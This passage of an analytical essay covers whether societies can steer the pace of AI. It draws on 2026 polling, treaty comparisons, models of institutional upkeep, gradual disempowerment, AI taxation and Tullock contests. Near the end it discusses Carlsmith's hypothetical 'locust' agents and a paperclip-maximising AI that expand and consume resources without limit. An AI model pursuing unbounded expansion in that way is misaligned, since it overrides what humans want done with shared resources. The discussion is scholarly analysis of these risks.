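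The Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chlorofluorocarbons (gases that damage the ozone layer), gives a better idea of what restraint requires. Anomaly reports Barrett's explanation of why it succeeded where the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases failed. Once enough countries had joined Montreal, they imposed trade sanctions on countries that refused to comply, so staying outside became expensive. Kyoto set limits for only 38 wealthy countries, so more than 150 others could benefit without doing anything. Anomaly adds that the gases covered by Montreal had cheap substitutes, while clean energy was still costly. Countries therefore lost far less by complying with Montreal than by refusing. A country that stopped developing AI today would give up much more, and countries that continue face no comparable penalty.

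Anomaly also criticises Barrett for treating bans on genetic enhancement and medical cloning as goods that benefit everybody. He argues that it isn't clear how many people have an informed opinion on such things, and that people may not want an outcome that a moral theory recommends. So one should check whether people want a slower pace of AI before calling it a shared good.

### The pace of AI in late 2026

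Many Americans think AI is developing too quickly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September poll of 2,140 adults in the United States, in which 64 per cent said AI was developing too quickly, 8 per cent said too slowly, and about a quarter thought the pace was right. Majorities of Democrats (76 per cent) and Republicans (54 per cent) wanted it slower. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports similar figures for February, with 63 per cent saying too quickly and 2 per cent too slowly. In a YouGov poll (2026) at the start of June, only 1 per cent thought AI was moving too slowly.

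In a Fox News poll, 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development of AI to rapid advancement, but they split over who should oversee it: 28 per cent chose the technology industry, 26 per cent state governments and 24 per cent Congress. In the September poll, 39 per cent trusted neither main party to handle AI well.

The heads of the leading AI companies have also called for a slower pace. The four biggest AI developers all endorsed one within nine hours on 12 September 2026 (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). President Trump rejected the idea two days later, saying that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). According to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026), Trump sees AI as central to competition with China, Congress was divided, and China was following its own course on regulation.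 Experts interviewed for *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) did not expect the two presidents to agree on one.

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle have made more than $3 trillion in future spending commitments, according to a Bloomberg total reported by The Next Web in October 2026 (*Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*). The total covers data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, along with some unrelated items. Dafoe used the term *technological momentum* for the way such investments make it harder to change course later. A company that has signed a 30-year lease on a data centre has to pay for it even if the company slows down.

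Voters have blocked some data centre construction. On 3 November 2026 Americans voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centres, and Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* reported that the industry lost almost all of them. This is steering in the strict sense, since a town that can forbid a data centre secures the result whatever the company wants. But a town's ban covers only its own land. The company can build elsewhere, and the pace of AI barely changes unless so many places refuse that building becomes slow or expensive everywhere. Opponents mostly objected to electricity bills, water use and air pollution, so the votes are weak evidence of how fast people want AI itself to develop.

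None of this shows that Americans can't control the pace of AI, because polls measure what people want, not what would happen if they tried to get it. Voters who think AI is moving too fast may care more about other issues when they choose a president. Saying "too fast" is also easier than accepting a particular slowdown and its drawbacks. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) noted in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, the AP's report on the September poll, that about half of adults wanted the government to give high priority to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said the same of competing with China.

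The companies' statements are hard to interpret too. They fit the race model well, in which each team would like all the teams to take more care but does worse if it alone does so. But the experts and former officials quoted in PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) thought two of the companies were seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules. If one of the companies slowed down while its rivals carried on, that would be better evidence of what it wants, and the rivals' response would show how much a single developer can affect the pace.

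Political leaders may be choosing the current pace of technological change. Trump wants the United States to move fast, and it is doing so. But he wants speed largely because of China, and China's leaders may reason the same way about the United States. If each country would slow down provided the other did, their rivalry sets the pace, much as rivalry sets the level of safety in the model. If either would race ahead regardless, its leaders are getting the pace they want and everyone else has to live with it. A citizen who wants a slower pace is in the same position either way, but it would be easy to persuade the leaders to accept a treaty only in the first case.

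### Objections about delay, demand and chips

Christiano's premise is that delays of a few decades scarcely change what is possible in the end. This supports slowing down at least as strongly as it supports doubts that the pace and direction of technological change matter in the very long run. If a fifty-year delay sacrifices almost nothing and more careful development lowers the chance of a permanent disaster by even 1 per cent, the delay is well worth it, and a society that can't choose it has lost something valuable.

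Many people, however, want technology to move faster. Someone with an incurable disease has reason to want faster progress, and a global slowdown would be imposed on her just as a global race is imposed on others. If nine of the ten groups wanted a pace of 8, a rule that let the tenth hold everyone to 2 would be hard to defend. But in the American polls on AI, the share who call the pace too slow never exceeds 8 per cent, and even combined with those who think it about right, they are a minority. People's use of AI, which defenders of speed might cite, is weak evidence that they support its pace, because a person who stops using it loses the benefits without slowing its development.

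A more practical objection is that the highest-pace rule may not describe AI well. Developers of the most advanced systems need huge numbers of advanced chips, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the machines that print the finest patterns on them. When every supplier in a chain has to cooperate, speed becomes a weakest-link good, meaning that one supplier can slow everyone down. A few governments that control the suppliers could do the same. Carl Shulman, who helped devise the race model, has argued that the major powers could force a slowdown.

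This may well be true for some years, until other countries build their own factories or programmers learn to do more with older chips. But it gives no power to an ordinary holder of resources. If one of the ten groups owns the only chip factory, it can secure a slow pace with its 10 units, and could do so even if the factory were worth only 2. The other nine groups can't secure a slow pace with their combined 90 units, so for them the pace depends on what the factory's owner wants and what they can offer it.

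## The upkeep of shared institutions

The owner of the only chip factory can set the pace of technological change only while the factory legally belongs to it. The big foreign oil companies, which captured most of the profits from oil outside the West until the late 1960s, depended on legal ownership in the same way. *The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) describes how almost every oil-exporting country in the developing world then seized their assets, in a wave that peaked between 1973 and 1976. The companies lost these assets because governments stopped recognising their ownership, not because they had invested badly or a rival had outgrown them.

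The ten groups' holdings also depend on recognition. A share in a company is an entry in a register, and it has value because a court will make the company honour it. A title to land is of little use if the police won't remove a trespasser. A group can hire its own guards, but a court it set up could settle disputes with the other nine only if they agreed to accept its rulings. So the first premise of the argument for share preservation, that each group's share persists, already relies on institutions the groups have to maintain together.

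Courts, registers and police protect what people have. Elections, a free press and public inquiries let people find out that something is going wrong and change course. A society can maintain the first kind of institution and neglect the second. Dubai, for example, set up English-language commercial courts to attract investors, but its residents can't vote their rulers out.

### An institution that loses a tenth a year

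Institutions wear out unless somebody keeps working on them, because judges retire and voting registers go out of date. Suppose that an institution has a quality of 100 at its best and loses a tenth of its quality each year, and that each unit of spending restores one point:

quality next year = 0.9 × quality this year + spending.

At a quality of 100, the institution loses 10 points a year, so it needs 10 units a year to stay there. The ten groups could pay 1 unit each out of their yearly income. But each group receives only part of the benefit of what it pays, so groups that decide separately give too little. If they give 4 units between them, quality after *t* years is

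40 + 60 × 0.9^*t*.

It falls to about 61 after ten years and eventually settles at 40, where the yearly loss equals the 4 units the groups put back.

Now suppose that the groups pay for their courts in full but give only 4 units a year to elections.

| Years | Quality of the courts | Quality of elections | Each group's share of private holdings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 10% |
| 1 | 100 | 94 | 10% |
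| 5 | 100 | 75 | 10% |
| 10 | 100 | 61 | 10% |
| 20 | 100 | 47 | 10% |

No private holding has shrunk, and each group is 0.6 units a year better off than if it had contributed its share of the full upkeep. Elections never lose more than 6 points in a year, so the decline may never feel like an emergency to anyone.

In this model, the groups can always repair the damage. After ten years, restoring elections to 100 within a year would take about 45 units, less than the 60 the groups have saved. Real repairs may be harder to arrange, since a government that no longer faces fair elections would have to agree to restore them.

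In the model, upkeep is also purely financial, but people have done much of it in other ways, such as serving on juries, obeying laws when nobody was there to enforce them, and occasionally refusing to carry out orders. One concern about AI is that states may stop needing people to do these things.

### Why states have needed their citizens

Kulveit and colleagues argue that states have served people partly because they couldn't run without workers, taxes, soldiers and a population that mostly complied without force. A state that needed skilled workers had reason to build schools, and one that needed a motivated army had reason to extend political rights. Even a dictator needs people to staff the police, and can't treat their families too badly.

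AI could weaken each of these ties. If AI systems produce most of the income, the state can fund itself by taxing their profits. Automated surveillance and weapons would leave fewer people in a position to refuse an order. Laws that AI systems draft and interpret might become too complicated for citizens to use without help from AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect that much of this could look like good government, with less crime and better public services. Elections might continue but have less and less influence on important decisions.

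Drago and Laine (2025) argue similarly in *The Intelligence Curse* that states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money, through taxes or profits, and can affect who stays in power. In their view, once AI can do people's jobs more cheaply, people will no longer bring in that money, and without an income they will find it harder to affect who stays in power. A common reply is that parents will always want human teachers. Drago and Laine answer that nobody in power will have an incentive to fund the schools.

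The name comes from the *resource curse*, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies. A state that earns its money from oil or minerals gains little by educating its people. Drago and Laine expect the effect of AI to be stronger, because oil can run out and an oil state still needs people to run its army and offices.

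A ruler who doesn't need people's taxes may still look after them, as a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog suggests. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had about the same resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained extremely poor. But Omanis could not have voted in a different government if the sultan had neglected them, which makes them lucky in Barry's sense.

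### Labour taxes and oil money

European states still get most of their tax revenue from people's work. According to the European Commission's *Tax revenue rebounds in 2024 after decade-low in 2023* (2026), taxes on labour, including social contributions, made up 51.5 per cent of tax revenue in the European Union in 2024, compared with 26.8 per cent for consumption taxes and 21.6 per cent for taxes on capital. Labour's share rose from 51.1 per cent in 2023 because salaries were growing.

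Drago and Laine suggest watching figures of this kind. They report that company taxes made up 11.5 per cent of the average revenue of OECD members, mostly rich countries, in 2022, whereas Norway gets about 30 per cent of its revenue from oil and Saudi Arabia 75 per cent. They say the curse is taking hold when other states' revenue starts to look like Norway's or Saudi Arabia's. The European figures don't show this yet, though they describe 2024 and AI has improved a great deal since. Norway also fits the argument poorly, because it remains a democracy with excellent public services.

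Political scientists have argued for years about whether oil keeps dictators in power. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, used data going back to 1800 and found no evidence that it does. Andersen and Ross reanalysed the same data and concluded that the finding held only until the 1970s. After 1980, countries with little or no oil became democracies at more than twice the rate of countries that produced at least $100 of oil per person a year. With a threshold of $500, the rate was five times as high.

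Andersen and Ross attribute the change to the seizures of the 1970s, which gave governments most of the profit from oil. If they are right, oil wealth affected politics when it reached the state. Taxing AI heavily may then not solve the problem, because the tax, like the seizures, would give governments a large income that doesn't depend on their citizens' work.

The best evidence for a more hopeful view is *The Political Resource Curse*, a study by Wiens, Poast and Clark of 166 countries between 1816 and 2006. Autocracies that depended more on resource income were less likely to become democracies, but dependence had no appreciable effect on whether existing democracies survived. Canada, Norway, Britain and the United States all had institutions that held leaders to account before they found large oil reserves, so their citizens could watch how the government used the money and stop attempts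 to dismantle those institutions. A democracy that comes to depend on AI revenue might be safe for the same reason.

There are two reasons for caution. First, Wiens and colleagues classify each country in each year as either a democracy or an autocracy, so a fall in the quality of elections from 100 to 61 might not show up in their data. Second, oil replaced only some of what these states needed from their people. Norwegians could still go on strike, and the army still needed them.

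Other studies of oil and democracy have mixed findings. Masi and Ricciuti's *Oil Discoveries and Democracy* compared 12 countries that made giant oil discoveries with similar countries that didn't, and found that in most cases the discoveries made the country less democratic in the long run. But Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse* notes that oil arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela, and that Indonesia and Mexico became democracies while they were major producers.

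### Public budgets when machines do more of the work

A state can run short of money for upkeep even while the economy grows. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) models this for the European Union, where governments tax labour more heavily than capital. When a machine takes over a task, some income moves from the worker to the machine's owner, and the state collects less tax on it.

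In the main scenario, machines take over a further 5 per cent of tasks in private business and 2.5 per cent in public services, and the economy grows by 12 per cent. If public services grow as much as people want, government deficits still rise by almost 1 per cent of the economy's output at unchanged tax rates. If governments only maintain existing services, deficits fall by 1.5 per cent of output. Public services could grow by 7.3 per cent without adding to the deficit, but people would want them to grow by 11.3 per cent.

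So automation on this scale doesn't deprive the state of revenue, but a richer public wants more services than existing taxes will pay for. A moderate tax rise could close that gap. The outlook is worse if foreign investors supply all the extra capital. Deficits then rise even if services stay as they are, because part of the income goes abroad and escapes domestic taxes.

Long (2026), in *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income*, calls the worry about tax revenue "likely overstated" and advises governments not to change what they tax on the assumption that labour income will decline. The current European figures are consistent with this, but they can't show what would happen if AI became able to do nearly every job, the case Korinek and Lockwood (2026) study in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*.

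In that case, taxes on wages stop being useful. If workers earn only 5 per cent of all income, even a tax that took their entire pay couldn't raise more than 5 per cent of income. Korinek and Lockwood would rely instead on consumption taxes, which people pay however they got their money. These would fail too if AI systems used most resources for things that no human consumes. The state would then have to tax the AI systems' capital directly, and in a simple version of their model the best rate is about 4 per cent a year. A higher rate would give people more now but leave less capital to grow for later.

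Economists have proposed many other taxes. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) lists proposals to tax wealth, robots, AI chips and tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a tax that companies would pay in shares, giving the public part ownership of them. The common objection that AI companies would move abroad applies to some taxes more than others. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), a levy on AI's value raised the same revenue, about 3.7 per cent of output, after four fifths of the AI servers moved out of the country, because the levy didn't depend on where the servers were.

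Money for upkeep therefore need not run out. The harder problem is whether the state would keep spending it as its citizens wish. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) argues that wages can rise while labour's share of income falls, but warns that democracies may become less stable if workers own little of the capital. This seems to imply that people should own more capital.

### Index funds and grants from AI taxes

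Tom Davidson's essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes a plan in which the state taxes AI and gives everyone some of the money. The law requires people to invest these grants and lets them spend only the interest. Everyone then has an income from capital, and the state doesn't have to redistribute money again each year.

Jan Kulveit, first author of the 2025 paper on gradual disempowerment, summed up this kind of answer in the comments as "everyone owns index funds" and "state taxes AIs". An index fund holds a small piece of every company on a list, such as the largest firms on a stock exchange, so its owner doesn't have to guess which will succeed. Kulveit doubted that a fund could keep up with a radically changing economy. If most of the growth happened in companies that weren't yet on the list, a saver could grow richer every year and still own a shrinking share of total wealth.

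Kulveit's second objection was that property and taxation both depend on the state, so a society that lived on them would depend on the state more heavily than before. Davidson asked why dependence would increase, since property already relies completely on the state. Another commenter answered for Kulveit that theft does limited damage to someone who can still earn wages. A pensioner who loses her pension, however, might starve.

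The same commenter pointed out that, at the time, most people in the United States and Canada could not legally invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. A defender of Davidson's view replied that such rules would restrict AI systems at least as much as humans, so they would concentrate wealth among the humans who were allowed to invest. That is a good answer to the fear that AI systems will own everything, but it doesn't help a group that can't invest in the fastest-growing part of the economy.

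Kulveit also warned that an institution may collect income in people's name while they have little say over it. His example was the British tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Kings once had a large say in what its predecessors collected and could spend the money, but the present king has neither power. A reader objected that English kings didn't lose their power gradually and unnoticed, since Charles I was executed and Parliament overthrew James II. The reader is right about how the kings lost power, and a similar struggle over AI would probably attract attention. But the example still shows that revenue can be collected in someone's name centuries after control of it has passed to others.

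Davidson's plan reduces the need for new political decisions every year, but courts and elections would still need upkeep, because only they could stop a later government from repealing the law that protects the grants. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that countries should pass taxes on AI soon, before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens. Passing these taxes early helps only if people can still defend them afterwards.

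### Resistance to decline

This account may make people seem too passive. *Why do we need social singularity?* objects that gradual scenarios, including Kulveit's, contain many processes that make matters worse and none that counteract them. It points to the Luddites, who broke power looms in England in 1811 and 1812, and to the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. Displaced professionals may organise better than weavers could. The paper also expects countries to diverge, since the European Union, with its stronger worker protections, may absorb the shock more easily than the United States.

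To add this kind of resistance to the upkeep model, suppose that people notice when elections get worse and each year put in the usual 4 units plus a tenth of the shortfall from 100. Quality then settles at 70 instead of 40. At 70, the shortfall of 30 leads people to put in 3 extra units, and the total of 7 covers the yearly loss.

But people learn about the decline from a free press and act on it through elections, so their response may weaken as those institutions weaken. If they manage only 80 per cent of the extra spending when quality is 80, 70 per cent when it is 70, and so on, quality settles at about 63. This is still much better than 40, so the critique is right that a forecast that ignores resistance is too gloomy. Resistance may still not be enough. The Luddites, as the paper acknowledges, had little lasting direct effect, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to help states predict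 and shut down unrest.

### Would secure owners pay for upkeep?

The ten groups have good reason to want working courts. In the model, a unit spent on courts this year adds one point to their quality next year, 0.9 the year after, and so on, for a total of ten points over all later years. If a point is worth 0.03 units a year to each group, the group that spent the unit gets back 0.3 units and the ten groups together get back 3. The spending is well worth it, but only if the groups agree to share it. Agreement should be fairly easy to reach, because every owner wants protection and the largest owners have the most to protect.

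Elections are a harder case. An owner who likes the present arrangements may prefer weak elections, because a fair one can lead to higher taxes or the closure of her factory. She may even spend money to make elections worse, which the model doesn't allow for.

Owners of AI companies may have a selfish reason to pay for shared institutions. Wiens and colleagues draw on a theory that democratic institutions grew out of bargains over money. Rulers needed taxes and loans from people who could move or hide their wealth. Those people wanted assurance that rulers would keep their promises, and they got it from institutions that let them hold rulers to account. By this reasoning, the owners should want an accountable government too, because an unaccountable one might take what they own, as many governments did with oil.

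However, this reason applies only to owners who fear for their property, and the ten groups don't, since by assumption their shares never change. The reason also weakens if the state finds a tax that the groups can't avoid by moving their servers, because the state then no longer needs their cooperation. And the bargain may protect only the people who took part in it. Eighteenth-century Britain had a Parliament that could restrain the king, but most British adults couldn't vote.

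Owners may also pay to keep everyone else content. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, argues that countries tax capital partly to make the economic system seem legitimate, and that this benefit may far exceed the harm from lower investment. He expects the case for such taxes to be even stronger once the owners of AI are enormously rich. This is a plausible reason for owners to accept high taxes, though they might be able to keep people just as content with generous grants and good hospitals, as Oman's ruler may have done, without giving anyone a vote.

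The groups with the clearest reason to maintain elections, a free press and inquiries are those that dislike the current course and hope to change it. If seven groups are happy with rapid technological change and three want it slower, the three could supply the full 10 units of yearly upkeep themselves, about 3.3 units each. Each would give up a third of its original holdings every year, and the election would still achieve nothing if the other seven ignored the result.

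## Competition that uses up resources while shares stay the same

Working courts save owners money because owners don't have to fight for what they have when everyone respects their property titles. Without such courts, groups may be able to keep their shares only by matching what their rivals spend. This spending can consume nearly all of the total resources, which contradicts the second premise of the argument for share preservation, that keeping shares stable does not consume the total.

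Suppose explorers find a mineral deposit worth 100 units on the sea floor, outside every group's territory, and no court can award it to anyone. Each of the ten groups has its usual 10 units, which it can spend on ships and guards. Each group gets a share of the deposit equal to its share of the total spending. The ships and guards have no other use.

Economists call this a *Tullock contest*, after Gordon Tullock, who published the model in 1980. If a group spends *x* and the other nine spend *Y* between them, the group's net gain is

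100*x*/(*x* + *Y*) − *x*.

One more unit of spending brings the group 100*Y*/(*x* + *Y*)² units of the deposit. The group keeps spending until this equals the 1 unit that it costs. Because the groups are alike, they all spend the same amount, which makes *Y* equal to 9*x*. Then

100 × 9*x*/(10*x*)² = 9/*x* = 1,

and *x* is 9. Each group spends 9 units, gets 10 and gains 1, so it ends up with 11 units. If all ten had spent only a token amount, they would have divided the deposit in the same way and had almost 20 units each. Every share is still 10 per cent, but nine tenths of the deposit's value is gone.

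No group can escape this by staying out. A group that did would keep its 10 units, but the others would have about 12.1 each, so its share would fall to 8.4 per cent.

In general, *n* equal groups waste (*n* − 1)/*n* of the prize. A single owner wastes nothing, two groups waste half, and a hundred waste 99 per cent. As with the flood defences, dividing the same wealth among more owners increases the loss.

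Groups waste even more when they try to preserve their relative shares. Suppose one group spends 10 units instead of 9. Its own gain falls slightly, from 1 unit to 0.99, but each rival's gain falls to 0.89, so the group pulls ahead. If the others copy it, as in the strategy-stealing assumption, they keep their shares, but all ten groups now spend 10 units to get 10, which uses up the whole value of the deposit. A group that then cut back to 9 would gain 0.09 units, but each of the others would gain 0.10, so it would fall behind. A group that wants to be as rich as possible therefore stops at 9, while one that wants above all to keep its share goes on to 10.

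### When spending decides less

The waste is smaller if extra spending brings less of an advantage. Suppose each group's part of the deposit is proportional to *x*^*r* instead of *x*, where *r* measures how decisive spending is. When *r* is 1 or less, the waste is *r*(*n* − 1)/*n*. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (Frankel and Kartik, 2026) gives an equivalent formula.

| Decisiveness (*r*) | A group that spends twice as much as another gets | Each group spends | Part of the deposit wasted |
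|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times as much | 9 units | 90% |
| 1/2 | 1.41 times as much | 4.5 units | 45% |
| 1/4 | 1.19 times as much | 2.25 units | 22.5% |
| 1/10 | 1.07 times as much | 0.9 units | 9% |

Courts and registers make *r* small, because a group can't use a bigger army to change an entry in the register. Geography and luck can also make *r* small.

Raising the price of ships doesn't help by itself. If the price doubled, each group would buy half as many ships and still spend 9 units. But if the increase were a tax, the groups would get back roughly half of what they spent.

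Some spending, such as on a military parade, is meant to demonstrate strength rather than seize anything. Frankel and Kartik studied competitions in which each competitor tries to win a prize by proving it is better than its rivals. They found that making the demonstration harder need not change the fraction of the prizes' value that is wasted. More prizes or fewer competitors reduce the waste. If the number of prizes is fixed and the number of similar competitors grows, the waste approaches the full value of the prizes.

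Contests with many rounds can be less wasteful. Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests*, studied two rivals who fight a series of battles for one prize. In a tug-of-war, which a side wins by going a certain number of victories ahead, an early lead discourages effort from both sides, because the one behind has little hope of winning and the leader meets little resistance. The rivals therefore spend only part of the prize's value, however large a lead the rules require. But if the prize goes to the first side to win many battles in a row, a leader can lose its advantage at any time, and the rivals may spend almost the whole value of the prize. Groups whose shares always stay level may have the same problem, since none of them gets far enough ahead to make the others give up.

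People seem to spend surprisingly little on political favours compared with what the favours are worth, which is one reason to doubt the model. Dickson et al. explain this by assuming that each further unit of the prize matters less to the people competing for it, so they put proportionally less effort into competing for large prizes than for small ones. If that is right, contests over enormous wealth might waste a smaller fraction of it than the basic model predicts.

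### Contests in the laboratory

People in experiments usually waste more than theory predicts. Lim, Matros and Turocy (2013), in *Bounded rationality and group size in Tullock contests*, gave each participant 1,200 tokens a round to spend on a chance of winning 1,000 tokens, worth $10. Spending more improved a participant's chance of winning, as buying more raffle tickets would. Participants played ten rounds in groups of two, four or nine, with new opponents each round.

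| People competing | Predicted total spending | Actual total spending, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $5.00 | about $6.50 |
| 4 | $7.50 | about $12.10 |
| 9 | $8.90 | $29.35 |

People in groups of nine should have spent about a dollar each, but they spent more than three dollars, roughly as much as people in pairs. Each group of nine spent almost three times what the prize was worth.

That result is extreme, but some overspending is normal. Sheremeta (2013), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, reviewed 30 studies and found significant overspending in 28. The median excess was 72 per cent. His later survey, *Experimental Research on Contests* (2018), also found overspending, although most of the theory's predictions about what raises or lowers spending held up.

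People spend more than theory predicts partly because they make mistakes. In one of Sheremeta's experiments, the theory predicted spending of 22.5 units each. Participants with 60 units to spend averaged 29.3, while those with 40 averaged 21.0, as one would expect if some of them were choosing more or less at random. People also like winning. In another experiment, the prize was worth nothing, and more than 40 per cent of participants still paid to compete for it. A competent AI adviser might help a group avoid the mistakes, but a loyal adviser would presumably still help its owner win if the owner enjoys winning.

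Results have been less extreme in contests where the prize is divided, as it is among the ten groups. In *Information feedback and contest structure in rent-seeking games*, Fallucchi, Renner and Sefton (2013) had groups of three play 60 rounds. When participants saw only their own earnings, their spending settled near the predicted level, two thirds of the prize. When they also saw their rivals' choices and earnings, it settled about 20 per cent higher, and there was evidence that people copied whoever had earned the most. The same copying drives the ten groups from 9 units to 10.

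Seeing everyone's results had the opposite effect when one winner took the whole prize. In later rounds, participants who saw only their own results spent 67 per cent more than predicted, which was more than the prize was worth. Those who saw everyone's results spent only 13 per cent more than predicted. Publishing what every group spends could therefore reduce or increase the waste, depending on how the groups divide the prize.

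### Arms races and the difference between burning and investment

An arms race is the most familiar example of this kind of competition. Suppose two neighbouring countries each spend 5 units on weapons because the other does. If each spent 1 unit, neither would have an advantage, and each would have 4 more units for other things. But a country that cut its spending alone might lose a war. If each country could trust the other to keep an agreement to disarm, both would save money.

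*Resource burning* is spending that defends or wins a relative position and leaves less for everyone to use. Spending is burning if all the competitors could cut it by the same proportion without losing anything they want. If ten farmers all dig fewer irrigation ditches, they harvest less food, so the ditches were an investment. Weapons are often a mixture of the two, since two rivals that both disarmed might be unable to deter a third country.

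Whether useful by-products make a contest less wasteful depends on who benefits from them. Suppose the deposit is worth 50 units, so that each group spends 4.5 units and gets a tenth of the deposit. If the ships can be used for fishing afterwards, and each group recovers half of what it spent, then competing costs half as much per unit spent. Each group therefore spends 9 units and recovers 4.5, so it still loses 4.5.

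By-products that benefit other people offset some of the waste without changing how much the groups spend. If the ships also map the sea floor, sailors can use the maps, but the groups ignore this benefit when they decide how much to spend. Sheremeta makes a similar point about research races, where society may want more spending because discoveries help people who didn't pay for them.

### Spending on AI computing

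Technology companies' spending on AI is hard to classify. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle were expected to make more than $700 billion in capital investments in 2026, about three quarters of it in AI infrastructure, according to *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure* (2026). *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) describes this spending as partly defensive, because a company that doesn't invest may lose business customers and partnerships with AI developers. It asks whether the investment brings in more money or only preserves the company's competitive position.

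The paper also gives a condition for the investment to pay. Each year's revenue from AI must cover running costs, the cost of capital, and that year's portion of the construction cost. For a data centre that costs 100 units, lasts five years, costs 10 units a year to run and has to earn 10 per cent on its capital, the required revenue is 20 + 10 + 10 = 40 units a year. If the equipment lasts only three years, the required revenue rises to about 53 units a year.

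A company can meet this condition and still waste resources, for example by earning its 40 units from customers taken from a rival whose data centre then stands idle. It might also lose money without wasting resources, if its customers get cheap computing that they value highly. Whether the spending is wasteful depends on what would happen if all five companies cut back together.

If all the companies building AI data centres built half as much, they would probably lose something useful, and so would other people, because there would be less computing to rent. As *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) explains, cloud companies commonly rent out AI computing by the hour, so customers who think it isn't worth the price can stop paying. That suggests much of the spending is investment. However, some customers are themselves competing to build the best AI model, and they may be renting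 computing mainly because their rivals do. Companies also pay extra to build quickly. If they all took twice as long to build the same data centres, none would fall behind the others, and they could buy better chips for the later ones.

*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found that Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft greatly increased their AI investment from 2023, while Apple made no comparable increase. This suggests that Apple thought it could stay out of the competition. It doesn't show that the others could have done the same, because Apple doesn't depend on renting out computing.

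My judgement-free test also leaves out side effects, such as the safety risks of a technology race, so spending that counts as investment may still be unwise.

### Burning the cosmic commons

This kind of contest could extend to the stars. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) considers a civilisation that spreads through space by sending out small craft, which he calls seeds. A seed lands at a star or another source of raw materials, grows into a colony and launches more seeds. Nobody enforces property rights in places nobody has reached, so each place belongs to whoever gets there first. Hanson thinks such rights would be especially hard to enforce against seeds travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light.

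If colonists differ in what they want, those who care most about speed move to the front. If some colonists find a way to go slightly faster without dying out, their descendants pull ahead and become the new front. After enough generations, the colonists at the front travel at the highest speed they can sustain, whatever the founders wanted.

This speed uses up enormous resources. In Hanson's model, a colony at the front launches many seeds, and on average only one survives to found another colony, so the colonies put their growth into replacing the seeds lost on the way. If people who fall behind the front keep their ancestors' preferences, they hurry after it instead of building something lasting. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks, because resources that take a long time to exploit are not worth stopping for.

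He meant the model partly to explain why astronomers see so many unused resources and no aliens, and he lists what it leaves out, including slower waves of colonists and agreements between colonies. He later wrote that our descendants' behaviour would depend on how strongly they coordinate (Hanson, 2008). *Space races*, a paper from the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, points out that Hanson's colonists make many short hops, so selection has many generations to act. Colonists who travelled very long distances would need only a few generations, so competition would have less chance to change what they wanted.

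### Competition that agreement cannot end

In his 2025 talk, Carlsmith uses the race for the stars as an example of competition that hurts everyone, which he calls negative-sum. If everyone wants to do something with the galaxies, they would all prefer to burn less of them on the way and would welcome an agreement to slow down. But this may not apply to Hanson's colonists, because after many generations of selection, those at the front may want only to stay there.

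Carlsmith uses the term "locusts" for agents that want only to expand and consume resources as fast as possible, though he later regretted that it makes them sound like pests. An AI that wanted only paperclips would need the galaxies as raw material, so it could agree with humans not to waste them. A locust might burn an entire galaxy to reach the next galaxy 1 per cent sooner, and it would have no reason to accept a slower pace. It might also enjoy building weapons, and then nobody could persuade it to end an arms race.

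Negative-sum competition can leave every share intact, as the contest over the deposit did, but competition with locusts changes the shares. Suppose ten groups start with equal holdings, which grow by 10 per cent a year if fully reinvested. Nine groups use 1 per cent of their holdings each year to live well, so they grow by 9 per cent. The tenth group consists of locusts, who reinvest everything and grow by the full 10 per cent. Even if nobody breaks an agreement or invests badly, the locusts' share rises from 10 per cent to about 22 per cent after 100 years and 91 per cent after 500, when the other groups have about 1 per cent each.

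Carlsmith admits the example is convenient, since he gives the locusts the preference that makes agreement impossible. But milder versions of the problem seem more likely. Competition tends to reward anyone who values power for its own sake, even a little, and anyone who doesn't consider whether a profitable strategy is wrong. He also leaves open how bad a world of locusts would be, because they would need intelligence to build spaceships, and intelligent beings might be conscious.

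Since locusts won't agree to stop, the alternative is to prevent anyone from creating them or to limit their growth. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would require a good deal of this, but he worries that the necessary controls could lead to tyranny or stagnation. The nine groups would also have to act before the locusts outgrow them. The groups start with 90 units and the locusts with 10, but after 500 years the locusts have more than ten times as much as all nine groups together.

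### How much would human values cost a competitor?

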